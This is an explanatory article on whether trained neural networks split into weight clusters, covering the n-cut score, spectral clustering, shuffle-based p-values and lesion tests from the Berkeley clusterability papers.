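# Clusters in the weights of neural networks, and whether they do separate jobs

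## What it means for a neural network to have parts

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, and a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one neuron affects another. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The finished weights look like noise, so researchers who want to understand a trained network have asked whether it has parts. In a drawing of the network with neurons as points and weights as lines, thicker for larger weights, the neurons may fall into clusters, which are groups with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to everything else. Trained networks often divide this way more cleanly than random ones do. It is an open question whether the clusters do different jobs or are only a by-product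 of how training distributes weight.

### Neurons, weights and training

The plainest design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its neurons stand in layers. The first layer holds the input (one neuron per pixel, say), the last holds the answer (one neuron per category), and the layers between them are called hidden. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and to none in its own. The output of neuron $j$, also called its activation, is

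$$o_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, o_i + b_j\Big)$$

where the $o_i$ are the outputs of the layer before, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve, for instance one that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A large positive weight means that neuron $i$ pushes neuron $j$ up, and a large negative one that it pushes $j$ down. A weight near zero means that the two have almost nothing to do with each other.

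Most of the networks in this line of research are small. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which sorted 28-by-28-pixel images into ten categories. Each network had 1,818 neurons and just under 400,000 weights.

Convolutional networks, or CNNs, suit images better. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the whole picture and records how strongly each patch matches it, so the layer doesn't need a separate weight for every pixel. The resulting map is called a channel, and each layer has many. In the clustering work, channels take the place of neurons. Filan and colleagues trained a small CNN with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, and also included larger networks from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, all standard image classifiers.

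Training starts from random weights. It runs a batch of examples through the network, computes an error score called the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that would lower the loss. One full pass through the examples is an epoch. Several optional additions to this procedure, discussed later, change what the weights look like.

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so that no neuron can depend on a few others always being present. Filan and colleagues dropped half the activations in their MLPs. L1 regularization adds $\lambda \sum |w|$ to the loss, which tends to drive weak weights to zero. L2 regularization adds $\lambda \sum w^2$ instead, which shrinks large weights the most and seldom removes any entirely. Pruning deletes the smallest weights outright. In the MLP experiments, Filan and colleagues trained normally for 20 epochs, then for 20 more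 while increasing the share of deleted weights from 50% to 90%.

The image collections are standard. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, each with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. All three have ten categories. ImageNet is a far larger and more varied collection of photographs. The MLPs classified about 98% of test images correctly on MNIST and 87 to 89% on Fashion-MNIST, and the VGG networks 86 to 91% on CIFAR-10. These benchmarks are old and easy, but networks this small take little enough compute to train many times, and studying clusters requires that repetition.

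### Why look for parts at all

Filan's (2024) doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, gives a practical reason to look for parts in a neural network. Large networks can have trillions of weights, and a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so nobody can understand such a network one neuron at a time. The task becomes manageable if the network resembles a computer program, with subroutines that one can read separately; otherwise, another approach is needed. The underlying concern is safety, because two networks can behave identically on every training example and still pursue different goals once conditions change. Testing them on more examples of the same kind will not tell them apart, but knowing what they compute might.

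The hope that such subroutines exist comes partly from other fields, where complicated systems that work tend to have parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, then repeatedly joins ten units into a larger one, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each piece added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build from.

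That argument explains why modular things are easier to make. It doesn't show that any particular process will make them, and gradient-based training doesn't put down half-finished assemblies as the watchmaker does. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed a more specific mechanism. They evolved small simulated networks to look at eight pixels and decide whether both the left and right halves contained a target pattern, a task that splits naturally in two. Networks selected only for correct answers never separated the left inputs from the right. When selection also favoured fewer and shorter connections, 56% of the runs produced that separation, and the networks also did better at the task. Selection against connections can therefore be enough to produce modules, even without directly rewarding modularity. Filan and colleagues cite this result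 as their reason for pruning, because deleting weights also pushes a network towards fewer connections.

### Two questions that look like one

A neural network can have parts in the structure of its weights or in what it does. Filan calls these structural separation and functional specialization. A network has structural separation if its neurons fall into groups with most of the connection strength inside them. It has functional specialization if each group performs its own sub-task, a property that Filan and his colleagues call local specialization. Structural separation does not establish functional specialization, as a made-up example shows.

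A hypothetical greenhouse controller has ten light sensors as inputs and two hidden neurons. Every connection has a weight of size 1.

In one version, five sensors hang from the roof with five spares beside them, so the two sets always give the same readings. One hidden neuron adds up the main sensors and the other adds up the spares. A single output neuron adds the two sums and determines whether the lamps switch on. If the first hidden neuron, its five sensors and the output neuron form one group and the rest form another, only one of the network's twelve connections crosses between the groups. The network splits cleanly in two, even though both hidden neurons do the same job.

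In a rearranged version of the network, five sensors are at the east end and five at the west. One hidden neuron adds all ten readings and controls the lamps. The other adds the east readings, subtracts the west ones, and controls the blinds. Each acts through its own output neuron. Removing the first hidden neuron disables only the lamps, and removing the second disables only the blinds, so each neuron has its own job. But every sensor connects equally strongly to both, because subtracting a reading means giving it a weight of −1, and the sign doesn't affect a connection's strength. Any division that puts the two hidden neurons in different groups cuts at least ten of the 22 connections, so someone who looked only at connection strengths would find no sensible place to divide the network.

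Experiments also show that sparse wiring can form clusters even when a task has no obvious sub-tasks to share out. Clune and colleagues tried a task with no natural halves, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from every pixel. The penalty on connections still made the networks more modular than those evolved without it, though less so than on the divisible task. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), deliberately enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and still fails to give the modules meaningful roles in the task.

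### Where the method came from

The idea of finding groups from connections alone comes from the study of social and biological networks. Girvan and Newman (2001), in *Community structure in social and biological networks*, looked for communities, meaning sets of nodes with dense connections among themselves and sparse ones to other sets. If only a few links join two communities, every shortest path between them must use one of those links, so each tends to lie on unusually many shortest paths. Their algorithm deletes the link that lies on the most shortest paths, recounts the paths, and repeats until the network splits into separate pieces. A 2009 review, *Community detection in graphs*, called it the most popular algorithm in the field.

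One test of the algorithm used friendships among the 34 members of a karate club that later broke up in a quarrel. The algorithm's first split matched the real factions except for one member. The friendship data did not include the break-up, so the break-up served as an independent check that the groups were meaningful. Clusters in a neural network need the same kind of check, which is much harder to find.

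There was another difficulty. An algorithm of this sort always returns some division, even for a completely random network. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, therefore proposed a score for how good a division is, and called it modularity:

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right)$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the fraction of all connections that lie inside group $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of connection ends that belong to group $i$. If connections were placed without regard to the groups, a fraction $a_i^2$ would fall inside group $i$ by chance, so $Q$ measures the excess over chance. It is 0 when the fraction of connections inside groups matches chance, and approaches 1 for very strong communities. Newman and Girvan found that networks with real community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The first version of the greenhouse network scores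 within this range, with $Q \approx 0.41$ for the division described above, even though it does one job twice. The second version, which does two separate jobs, scores at most about 0.05 for any two-way division that puts the hidden neurons in different groups. In the pixel experiment of Clune and colleagues, the penalty on connections raised $Q$ from 0.18 to 0.42.

In network science, "modularity" is a technical term that describes only a network's structure. The Berkeley research on neural networks mostly uses a different score, the normalized cut or n-cut, which is low when little connection strength crosses between groups. A claim that a network is "modular" may rest on the modularity score $Q$, on n-cut, or on evidence about function, and these can lead to different conclusions.

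*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) was the first sustained attempt to apply community detection to trained networks. The paper pointed out that neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other, whereas members of a community are usually assumed to be connected. It therefore grouped neurons within each layer if they connected to much the same neurons in the layers before and after. The method first discards all weights below a threshold. It then fits a statistical model in which every member of a community has the same probabilities of connecting to each neuron in the neighbouring layers, and assigns each neuron to its most likely community.

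To test the method, they generated data from three unrelated small networks, each with 15 inputs, and trained one network with 45 inputs on the combined data, using an L1 penalty. The method recovered the three hidden parts. It still more or less worked when they linked the three source networks with up to seven extra bundles of connections, but failed with eight or more. On data of this kind, networks with a higher $Q$ also tended to make smaller errors on new examples, with correlations as strong as −0.61. On real statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. Clean division went with good performance when the experimenters had built separate problems into the data, which is weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

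In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), Watanabe and colleagues then tested what each community does. They replaced all of a community's outputs with their averages over the training data, so that it carried no information about the particular input, and measured how much each of the network's outputs changed. In a network with three planted parts, each community affected only its own outputs. In a network that classified ten kinds of simple line drawing, such as hearts, arrows and faces, several communities in the same layer drew on similar regions of the image or contributed to similar answers. The team said this made the communities' individual roles hard to interpret, and suggested that such communities might be redundant.

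As Filan and colleagues later noted, these studies did not compare their results with chance, so they did not show that trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights arranged differently. The Berkeley group's main contribution was to supply that comparison. Its first paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called each cluster a "module" and used "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably. The paper defined a module only by the weights, although the dictionary entry it quoted for "modular" also requires each module to perform some specified function. The group later replaced that paper with two. The 2021 paper on structure used "clusterability" instead of "modular" in its title, and its conclusion expresses only a hope that networks are also "in some sense modular". The other, *Quantifying Local Specialization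 in Deep Neural Networks*, examined function by testing whether the clusters matter to the network's accuracy and whether their neurons belong together.

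## How a network is turned into a graph and divided

To compare trained networks with chance, the Berkeley group needed a fixed method for finding clusters and a measure of how well separated they are. The method turns the network into an undirected graph, called the weight graph, and divides it with an algorithm from image processing. The measure of separation is called the n-cut.

### From weights to edges

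In the graph of an MLP, each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the ten outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. The adjacency matrix $A$ holds these edge weights, with $A_{ij} = A_{ji} = |w_{ij}|$ and a zero wherever two neurons have no connection. Pruning removes every connection from some neurons, and Filan and colleagues leave those neurons out of the graph because they no longer do anything in the network.

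A small example network has inputs $a$ and $b$, hidden neurons $c$ and $d$, and outputs $e$ and $f$. The connections $a$–$c$, $b$–$d$, $c$–$e$ and $d$–$f$ have size 0.9. The connections $a$–$d$, $b$–$c$, $c$–$f$ and $d$–$e$ have size 0.1. The strong connections form two chains, $a$–$c$–$e$ and $b$–$d$–$f$, and the weak ones link the two chains.

Convolutional networks need one more step, because each pair of channels is connected by a grid of weights, called a kernel slice, instead of a single weight. The edge weight in the graph is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A slice that detects vertical edges in an image might have positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right that add up to zero, but it would still count as a strong connection. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got essentially the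 same results. Their graph includes only the channels of the convolutional layers, leaving out the input image and the fully connected layers at the end.

Many CNNs contain batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel by its running standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$, so the raw weights don't accurately measure how strongly one channel affects the next. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore multiply each weight by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In ResNets, "skip connections" carry a layer's output past the next layers as well as into them. When an output feeds several layers, they count it as a separate neuron for each.

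The graph leaves out a good deal. It has no biases, although a large negative bias can keep a neuron silent. It has no signs, which is why the two jobs in the greenhouse example left no trace in it. And it involves no data, since one can build it without running the network on a single image. That makes the result independent of any choice of test images, but it also means that an edge records the size of a weight and not its influence. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, for instance, so the weights leading out of them never affect an answer. Any that survive pruning count in the graph like all the others. (Hod and colleagues also built graphs from correlations between activations, which do need data.)

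### Scoring a division

The score needs three quantities. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a group $X$ is the sum of its members' degrees, $\mathrm{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i$. The weight between two groups, $W(X, Y)$, is the total weight of the edges that run from one to the other. For a division into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, with $\bar{X}_i$ standing for everything outside $X_i$,

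$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term is the share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster, so a lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

In the small network, $c$ and $d$ have degree 2 and the other four neurons have degree 1. The groups $\{a,c,e\}$ and $\{b,d,f\}$ each have volume 4. The four weak edges between them have a total weight of 0.4, so the n-cut is $0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2$.

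Rearranging the weights in the first layer can give both of $a$'s connections size 0.9 and both of $b$'s size 0.1. The weight crossing between the same two groups then rises to 1.2, the volumes become 4.8 and 3.2, and the n-cut is $1.2/4.8 + 1.2/3.2 = 0.625$. No other division into two groups has a lower n-cut. The network has the same eight weights in the same layers as before, so the n-cut has tripled only because their positions within the first layer changed.

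Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, wanted to separate photographs into regions, treating each pixel as a node. They point out that minimizing only the weight of the cut edges tends to split off single stray nodes. Dividing by volume is meant to prevent this. In the rearranged network, for example, neuron $b$ has a degree of only 0.2, so isolating it cuts a weight of 0.2, far less than the 1.2 for an even split. But that 0.2 is all the weight $b$ has, so its term in the n-cut is 1 and the whole score is 1.03, much worse than the even split's 0.625.

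### What the numbers mean

Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, with equal probability, and then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons, with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge's other end lies outside the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. So n-cut$/k$ is roughly the share of edge weight that leaves its cluster. It is 10% for the first small network and 31% for the rearranged one. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives a similar interpretation for two groups, where a random walker moves along the edges, more often along heavy ones, and seldom changes groups if the n-cut is low.

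If someone assigned neurons at random to 12 clusters of equal volume, about 11/12 of the edge weight would leave its cluster, giving an n-cut of about 11. The worst possible score is 12. Untrained MLPs of the kind that Filan and colleagues used score between 10.2 and 10.4, because the algorithm searches for a good division and can find one slightly better than chance even in random weights. Trained and pruned MLPs mostly score between 8 and 9, so around 70% of their edge weight still leaves its cluster. These groupings are much weaker than the two chains in the small example, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

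Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged, so general growth of the weights during training doesn't affect it. The n-cut does depend on the number of clusters. A random balanced division into $k$ clusters scores about $k-1$, which is 3 for the four clusters of the 2020 paper and 15 for the 16 that Hod and colleagues used on their smaller networks. Hod and colleagues also put a factor of one half in front of the sum, which reduces the 15 to 7.5. They took this factor from von Luxburg, who includes it in the definition although the tutorial's later derivations only work without it. Shi and Malik don't use the factor, and neither do the textbook chapter *Spectral Clustering* and the more recent *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Halving every score doesn't change which division is best or whether a trained network scores better than a random one, so the factor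 only matters when comparing raw scores across papers.

The layered design of neural networks restricts which groups can score well. Neurons in the same layer share no edges, so all the edges of a cluster drawn from a single layer lead outside it, and it contributes 1 to the n-cut. Good clusters therefore have to span layers. They may run side by side through the network, like the two chains, or lie one behind the other. If an MLP has five sets of connections with equal total weight, and it is cut through the middle set, one fifth of each half's volume crosses the cut. This gives an n-cut of 0.4, compared with 1 for a random division into two. Any such network can have this score, however its weights are arranged within each layer.

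This probably explains an odd result in the appendix of Filan and colleagues. With $k=2$, both trained networks and shuffled copies scored a little over 0.3, and no trained network stood out. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, the results agreed with those for 12. An MLP with six layers of neurons can be cut by depth in only a few places, fewer than a deeper network, so as $k$ grows the algorithm has to divide it in some other way.

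Another complication is that the graph can change even when the network's function does not. Most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As Filan and colleagues note, multiplying everything coming into a ReLU neuron by a positive constant and dividing everything going out by the same constant does not change the function the network computes. In the rearranged network, for example, we can multiply the weights into $c$ by 3 and divide those out of it by 3, then do the reverse for $d$, scaling any biases on $c$ and $d$ along with their incoming weights. The best division is then $\{a,b,c\}$ against $\{d,e,f\}$, and the n-cut falls from 0.625 to 0.2, the same as for the two clean chains, although every output is unchanged.

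Rescaling a network's weights can change its n-cut without changing what the network does. When Filan and colleagues trained networks specifically for a low n-cut, they fixed the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every step so that training couldn't lower the score by rescaling alone. Their other measurements use the weights as training left them. Ordinary training doesn't reward a low n-cut, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favor rescaling that lowers the score, but these scores still depend on how the weights happen to be scaled.

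### Finding a good division

The best division is hard to find, although any given division is easy to score. There are about $10^{547}$ ways to divide the 1,818 neurons of an MLP into two groups. Shi and Malik include a proof by Papadimitriou that minimizing the n-cut is NP-complete, even for graphs laid out as simple grids. No known algorithm solves every large case of such a problem exactly in a reasonable time. Spectral clustering instead solves an easier problem and converts its solution into a division.

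The easier problem uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $D$ be the matrix with the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$. If each neuron $i$ receives a number $x_i$, then

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. Suppose every neuron in a cluster $X$ gets the number $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X)}$ and every other neuron gets 0. Edges wholly inside or wholly outside the cluster contribute nothing, because both ends have the same number. Each edge between the cluster and the rest of the network contributes its weight divided by $\mathrm{vol}(X)$. The sum is therefore $W(X,\bar{X})/\mathrm{vol}(X)$, which is the cluster's term in the n-cut. Minimizing the n-cut is the same as choosing $k$ lists of numbers of this kind, one per cluster, so that the total of their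 sums is as small as possible.

What makes the problem hard is that each list may contain only two values, since a neuron is either in the cluster or out of it. The relaxation drops that rule and allows any real numbers, while keeping a condition on the size of the lists and another that stops them from duplicating each other. Standard linear algebra solves this version quickly. The best lists are the eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$, that have the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, and that constant is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvectors are the solutions $u$ of

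$$L u = \lambda D u$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and one of its eigenvectors gives every neuron the same value. If the graph consists of several disconnected pieces, there is an eigenvalue of 0 for each piece, with an eigenvector that marks out that piece and nothing else. When weak edges join the pieces, these eigenvalues rise slightly above 0 and the values within each piece stay close together. This is why eigenvectors can reveal clusters that no one has labelled.

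The algorithm, as Filan and colleagues run it, has four steps:

1. Compute $L_{\text{norm}}$ and the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Give each neuron $k$ coordinates, one from each eigenvector, so that every neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space. This is the embedding.
3. Group the points with k-means. This procedure places $k$ centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
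4. Put the neurons whose points share a group into one cluster, and compute the n-cut of that division on the original graph.

For the first small network, the second eigenvector is 1 on $a$, $c$ and $e$ and −1 on $b$, $d$ and $f$. Its eigenvalue is 0.2, equal to the n-cut. The relaxed solution already has only two values, so converting it back into a division loses nothing.

The method narrowly misses the best division of the rearranged network. The second eigenvector has the values 1 and −1 for $c$ and $d$, and about 1.41 and −1.41 for $e$ and $f$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ both get 0, because each spreads its weight equally over $c$ and $d$ and so belongs no more to one side than the other. The eigenvalue is 0.43, lower than the n-cut of any actual division. The tightest k-means grouping puts both inputs on the same side, for instance $\{a,b,c,e\}$ against $\{d,f\}$. That division has an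 n-cut of 0.64, and the best one has 0.625.

On larger graphs the loss can be much greater. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs that one can divide evenly by cutting two edges, while a closely related algorithm splits them lengthwise and cuts more edges the larger the ladder is. She concludes in her tutorial that the relaxed solution comes with no guarantee of quality. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) says that some of the tutorial's claims about guarantees are wrong, and for a division into two, a result called the Cheeger inequality does relate the second eigenvalue to how well a graph can be divided. Still, the n-cut in these papers is the score of the division the algorithm found, which may not be the lowest possible score. Comparing a trained network with a random one assumes that the algorithm misses the lowest score by about the same amount on both.

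Shi and Malik used their method more cautiously. They split the graph in two with the second eigenvector and then repeated the process on each half, because they found that errors build up across the higher eigenvectors and make them unreliable. They also ignored eigenvectors whose values changed smoothly from node to node, since many cutting points would score about equally well and the choice among them would be arbitrary. The version in the neural network papers uses all $k$ eigenvectors at once and doesn't filter out the smooth ones.

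The division can also be unstable, because the outcome of k-means depends on where the centres start. The software therefore tries ten random starts and keeps the tightest grouping. Filan and colleagues raised this to 100 for the ImageNet networks, whose clusters varied more between runs. Some MLPs with L2 regularization had n-cuts close to zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The team judged that these scores did not describe the bulk of the network, and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. This is reasonable, but it means the L2 results come from a selected set of networks.

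### What to compare the score with

An n-cut of 8.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical n-cut of a network that has no meaningful clusters. The simplest comparison is with randomly initialized, untrained networks of the same shape. A trained network with a lower n-cut than these has greater absolute clusterability. This comparison shows whether the n-cut changed during training, but not why. Training and pruning leave a few large weights among many small or missing ones, and this unevenness lowers the n-cut even when the weights' positions are random.

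Filan and colleagues therefore also compare each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. They randomly reorder the entries of each layer's weight matrix, build a new graph and rerun the clustering procedure. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the zeros, but in a different arrangement. For CNNs they instead shuffle the edges of the finished graph, which keeps the numbers within each kernel slice together but changes which two channels the slice joins. A network has relative clusterability if it scores lower than its shuffled copies.

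Shuffling a network's weights destroys clusters, but it also evens out differences in degree between neurons. For example, a trained network may have large weights on pixels in the middle of the image and small weights on pixels at the edge, and shuffling spreads these weights evenly across the image. Some of the gap between a network and its shuffled copies may come from losing patterns like this. The modularity score $Q$ already allows for differences in degree when estimating what would occur by chance.

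For pruned networks, the Berkeley group used a stricter comparison, shuffling only the non-zero weights in each layer and leaving every zero in place. The shuffled copies have the same pattern of connections as the trained network. If the trained network still scores lower, its clusters must depend partly on the sizes of the weights, not only on which connections survived pruning. In a network without zeros, this is the same as an ordinary shuffle.

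To turn such a comparison into a probability, one counts how many shuffled copies score as low as the trained network or lower. If there are $R$ copies and $r$ of them do, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{R+1}$$

The p-value estimates how often a random arrangement would do at least as well, and it is one-sided because only low scores count. The rule is standard for tests that use random copies, and *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* presents it as the rank of the real result divided by $1+R$. The extra 1 is included because shuffling could have produced the trained network's own arrangement. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published work in genomics often leaves it out. The omission makes p-values too small by about $1/R$, a minor error in a single test that can be serious across many.

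Even if a network scores lower than every shuffled copy, $p$ cannot fall below $1/(R+1)$. Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffles for most networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, just under 0.02. They used 100 for the ImageNet networks, which gives a minimum of 1/101, and the 2020 paper used 320, which gives 1/321. A p-value of 0.02 in these experiments therefore often means that the network scored lower than every shuffle, and it would have been smaller with more shuffles. Running more shuffles takes more computing time because each one has to be clustered. Training several networks also strengthens the evidence. If five separately trained networks each score lower than all 50 of their own shuffles, luck is a very poor explanation, even though none of the five p-values is below 1/51.

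The p-value also depends on the size of the network. The small example looks very clusterable, with an n-cut of 0.2, but there are only 36 distinct ways to shuffle its two layers, and six of them, counting the original, have a division with an n-cut of 0.2. The p-value would therefore settle near 1/6 however many shuffles one ran. One of the six puts the large weights on the connections into $c$ and out of $d$, so its two clusters are the front and back of the network, with only weak connections between them. In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, a random arrangement is very unlikely to match a strongly clustered one.

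Because the p-value stops at its floor, Filan and colleagues also report a Z-score, which measures how far the trained network lies from its shuffled copies:

$$Z = \frac{\text{n-cut of the trained network} - \text{mean n-cut of the shuffles}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts}}$$

A negative Z-score means that the network is more clusterable than its shuffles. Suppose that 50 shuffles have an average score of 9.2 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Networks that score 9.05 and 8.4 could both be lower than all 50 and have the same p-value of 1/51, but their Z-scores would be about −4 and −20. Even a large Z-score can reflect a small difference, because shuffled copies of a big network all score nearly the same. In this example, the Z-score of −20 corresponds to a fall from 77% to 70% in the share of edge weight that leaves its cluster.

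## The view that clusters are working parts, and the rival view that they are by-products

If a network scores lower than all of its shuffled copies, its clusters may each do a separate part of the network's work. But the clusters may instead be a side effect of how training and pruning distribute weight, in which case we would learn little from them about how the network computes its outputs.

### Clusters as working parts

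Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Stephen Casper, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who wrote the Berkeley papers in varying combinations, set out to find support for the first explanation. Filan and colleagues hypothesized that clusterability comes from parts of the network "independently computing different things". Suppose a clothing classifier has some neurons that work together to recognize sleeves and others that work together to recognize heels. The sleeve neurons use a lot of information from each other and hardly any from the heel neurons. A strong connection between the two groups would mostly add noise, so training is unlikely to build one, and pruning will probably delete a weak one. This leaves two groups with strong links inside each and weak links between them. If training generally works like this, a researcher could reason backwards from clusters to jobs using only the weights.

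This would be useful because, as Filan points out, researchers have no agreed way to find large-scale structure in a network without first analysing it in detail or committing to a particular set of inputs. The weight graph can be studied without doing either. Filan also contrasts two ways of thinking about a trained network, both from a standard textbook on deep learning. In one, each layer detects richer features than the last, going from edges to corners to parts of objects. In the other, the layers are successive steps of a computer program, and some activations may keep track of the program's progress, like a counter, without describing anything in the image. Filan leans towards the second view, in which subroutines are the natural things to look for.

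Some evidence for such parts already existed. Researchers studying an image classifier by hand had found a channel that detects cars by combining the outputs of channels for windows, car bodies and wheels. Finding such groups one at a time is slow, and the Berkeley researchers hoped that clustering could find candidates automatically.

Hod and colleagues describe an idealized modular network to define what would count as success. In this network, each sub-task is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and each group carries out only one sub-task. If the first two properties hold, removing a group must hurt accuracy, because no other group can take over its work. Hod and colleagues call such a group important. If the third holds, a group's neurons should respond to inputs with the features relevant to its sub-task, which makes the group coherent.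 Importance and coherence are proxies for local specialization, which also requires that the sub-task make sense to a person. Checking this directly would take a person's judgement for every group.

A network can fail these proxy tests even if it has working parts. A network with a backup for every part would have no important groups, even if each group had a clear job. A group that did internal bookkeeping might not respond consistently to any feature of the image. Failure is therefore stronger evidence against the idealized network than against the general idea of working parts.

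### The first lesions

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* contains the group's first attempt to connect clusters with function. The team took a pruned MLP trained on Fashion-MNIST, divided it into ten clusters, and switched off parts of it to see how much accuracy fell. Each lesion removed one subcluster, meaning the neurons of one cluster that lie in one layer. (The paper's word is "sub-module".)

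A subcluster had to meet three conditions to count as important:

- Removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.
- The loss was larger than one would expect from removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer.
- It contained at least 5% of the neurons in its layer.

Nine of the 24 subclusters qualified, which modestly supports the view that clusters are working parts. In those nine, the clustering algorithm, which had no access to images or answers, picked out neurons that the network depended on more than it depended on a random selection. The result comes from one network, and the other 15 subclusters may have failed for different reasons, such as being very small or having substitutes elsewhere.

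The team then removed important subclusters in pairs, to work out which ones pass information to which. Let $X$ be a subcluster in an earlier layer and $Y$ one in a later layer, and let $\mathrm{acc}(S)$ be the network's accuracy after a lesion of the neurons in $S$. The extra damage from removing $X$ when $Y$ is already gone is

$$\mathrm{acc}(Y) - \mathrm{acc}(X \cup Y)$$

If this loss is large enough, and larger than the loss from random neurons, $X$ is important conditional on $Y$. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ in the test shows whether $Y$ is important conditional on $X$.

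Suppose $X$ is important on its own but stops being important once $Y$ is removed. The paper conjectures that everything useful in $X$ reached the output through $Y$, since otherwise losing $X$ would still hurt. If $Y$ stops being important once $X$ is removed, $Y$ presumably depended on $X$ for everything useful it did. When each remains important without the other, the test doesn't settle whether they are connected. Drawing an arrow for each inferred link gives a dependency graph, a rough map of how information moves through the network.

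The inference is weaker than it looks, because some of the paired lesions that the paper classed as unimportant still reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. A loss that large passes the one-point threshold, but it can still fail the comparison with random neurons if removing random neurons from an already damaged network does about as much harm. The claim that all of $X$'s information goes through $Y$ requires the extra damage to be close to zero.

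Even an extra loss of exactly zero wouldn't prove a link. For example, a network that reads two handwritten digits and reports the last digit of their sum could have one part that reads the left digit and another that reads the right, with no exchange between them until their results are combined near the output. Removing either part leaves the network guessing, with an accuracy of about 10%. Removing the other part as well causes no further loss, because accuracy is already at chance. Under the rule, there would be an arrow between two parts that work independently. Ruling this out would require tracing the signal itself, for instance by changing the output of $X$ and checking whether $Y$ responds.

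The lesion experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Removing either of two subclusters could lower accuracy by five points, even if one removal ruined the network's recognition of boots and the other made it slightly worse at everything. In the paper's broader impact statement, the team cautions that the work reveals almost nothing about what each module does.

### The case for by-products

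The rival view has no single author. It is based on several ways a network could get a low n-cut without its clusters doing separate jobs.

Uneven weights alone can make a network easier to divide into clusters. If all eight weights in the six-neuron network from the previous section are equal, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of exactly 1. If each layer instead has two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1, there are 36 possible arrangements, and the best n-cut averages about 0.54 across them. Most of these arrangements follow no design, but there is usually a way to divide the network that cuts mainly small weights. Sparsity is an extreme form of unevenness, and its effect is visible in real networks. Untrained MLPs score above 10, while shuffled copies of pruned ones score a little over 9, which means that much of the drop after training and pruning does not depend on where the weights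 are.

Duplicate neurons could also produce clusters. Dropout favors networks with duplicate neurons, because any neuron may be missing at any training step. Near copies in one layer have strong connections to the same neurons before and after them, so spectral clustering tends to group them together. Such a cluster might contain several copies of one feature detector. In the first greenhouse network, duplication instead produced two separate clusters that did the same job.

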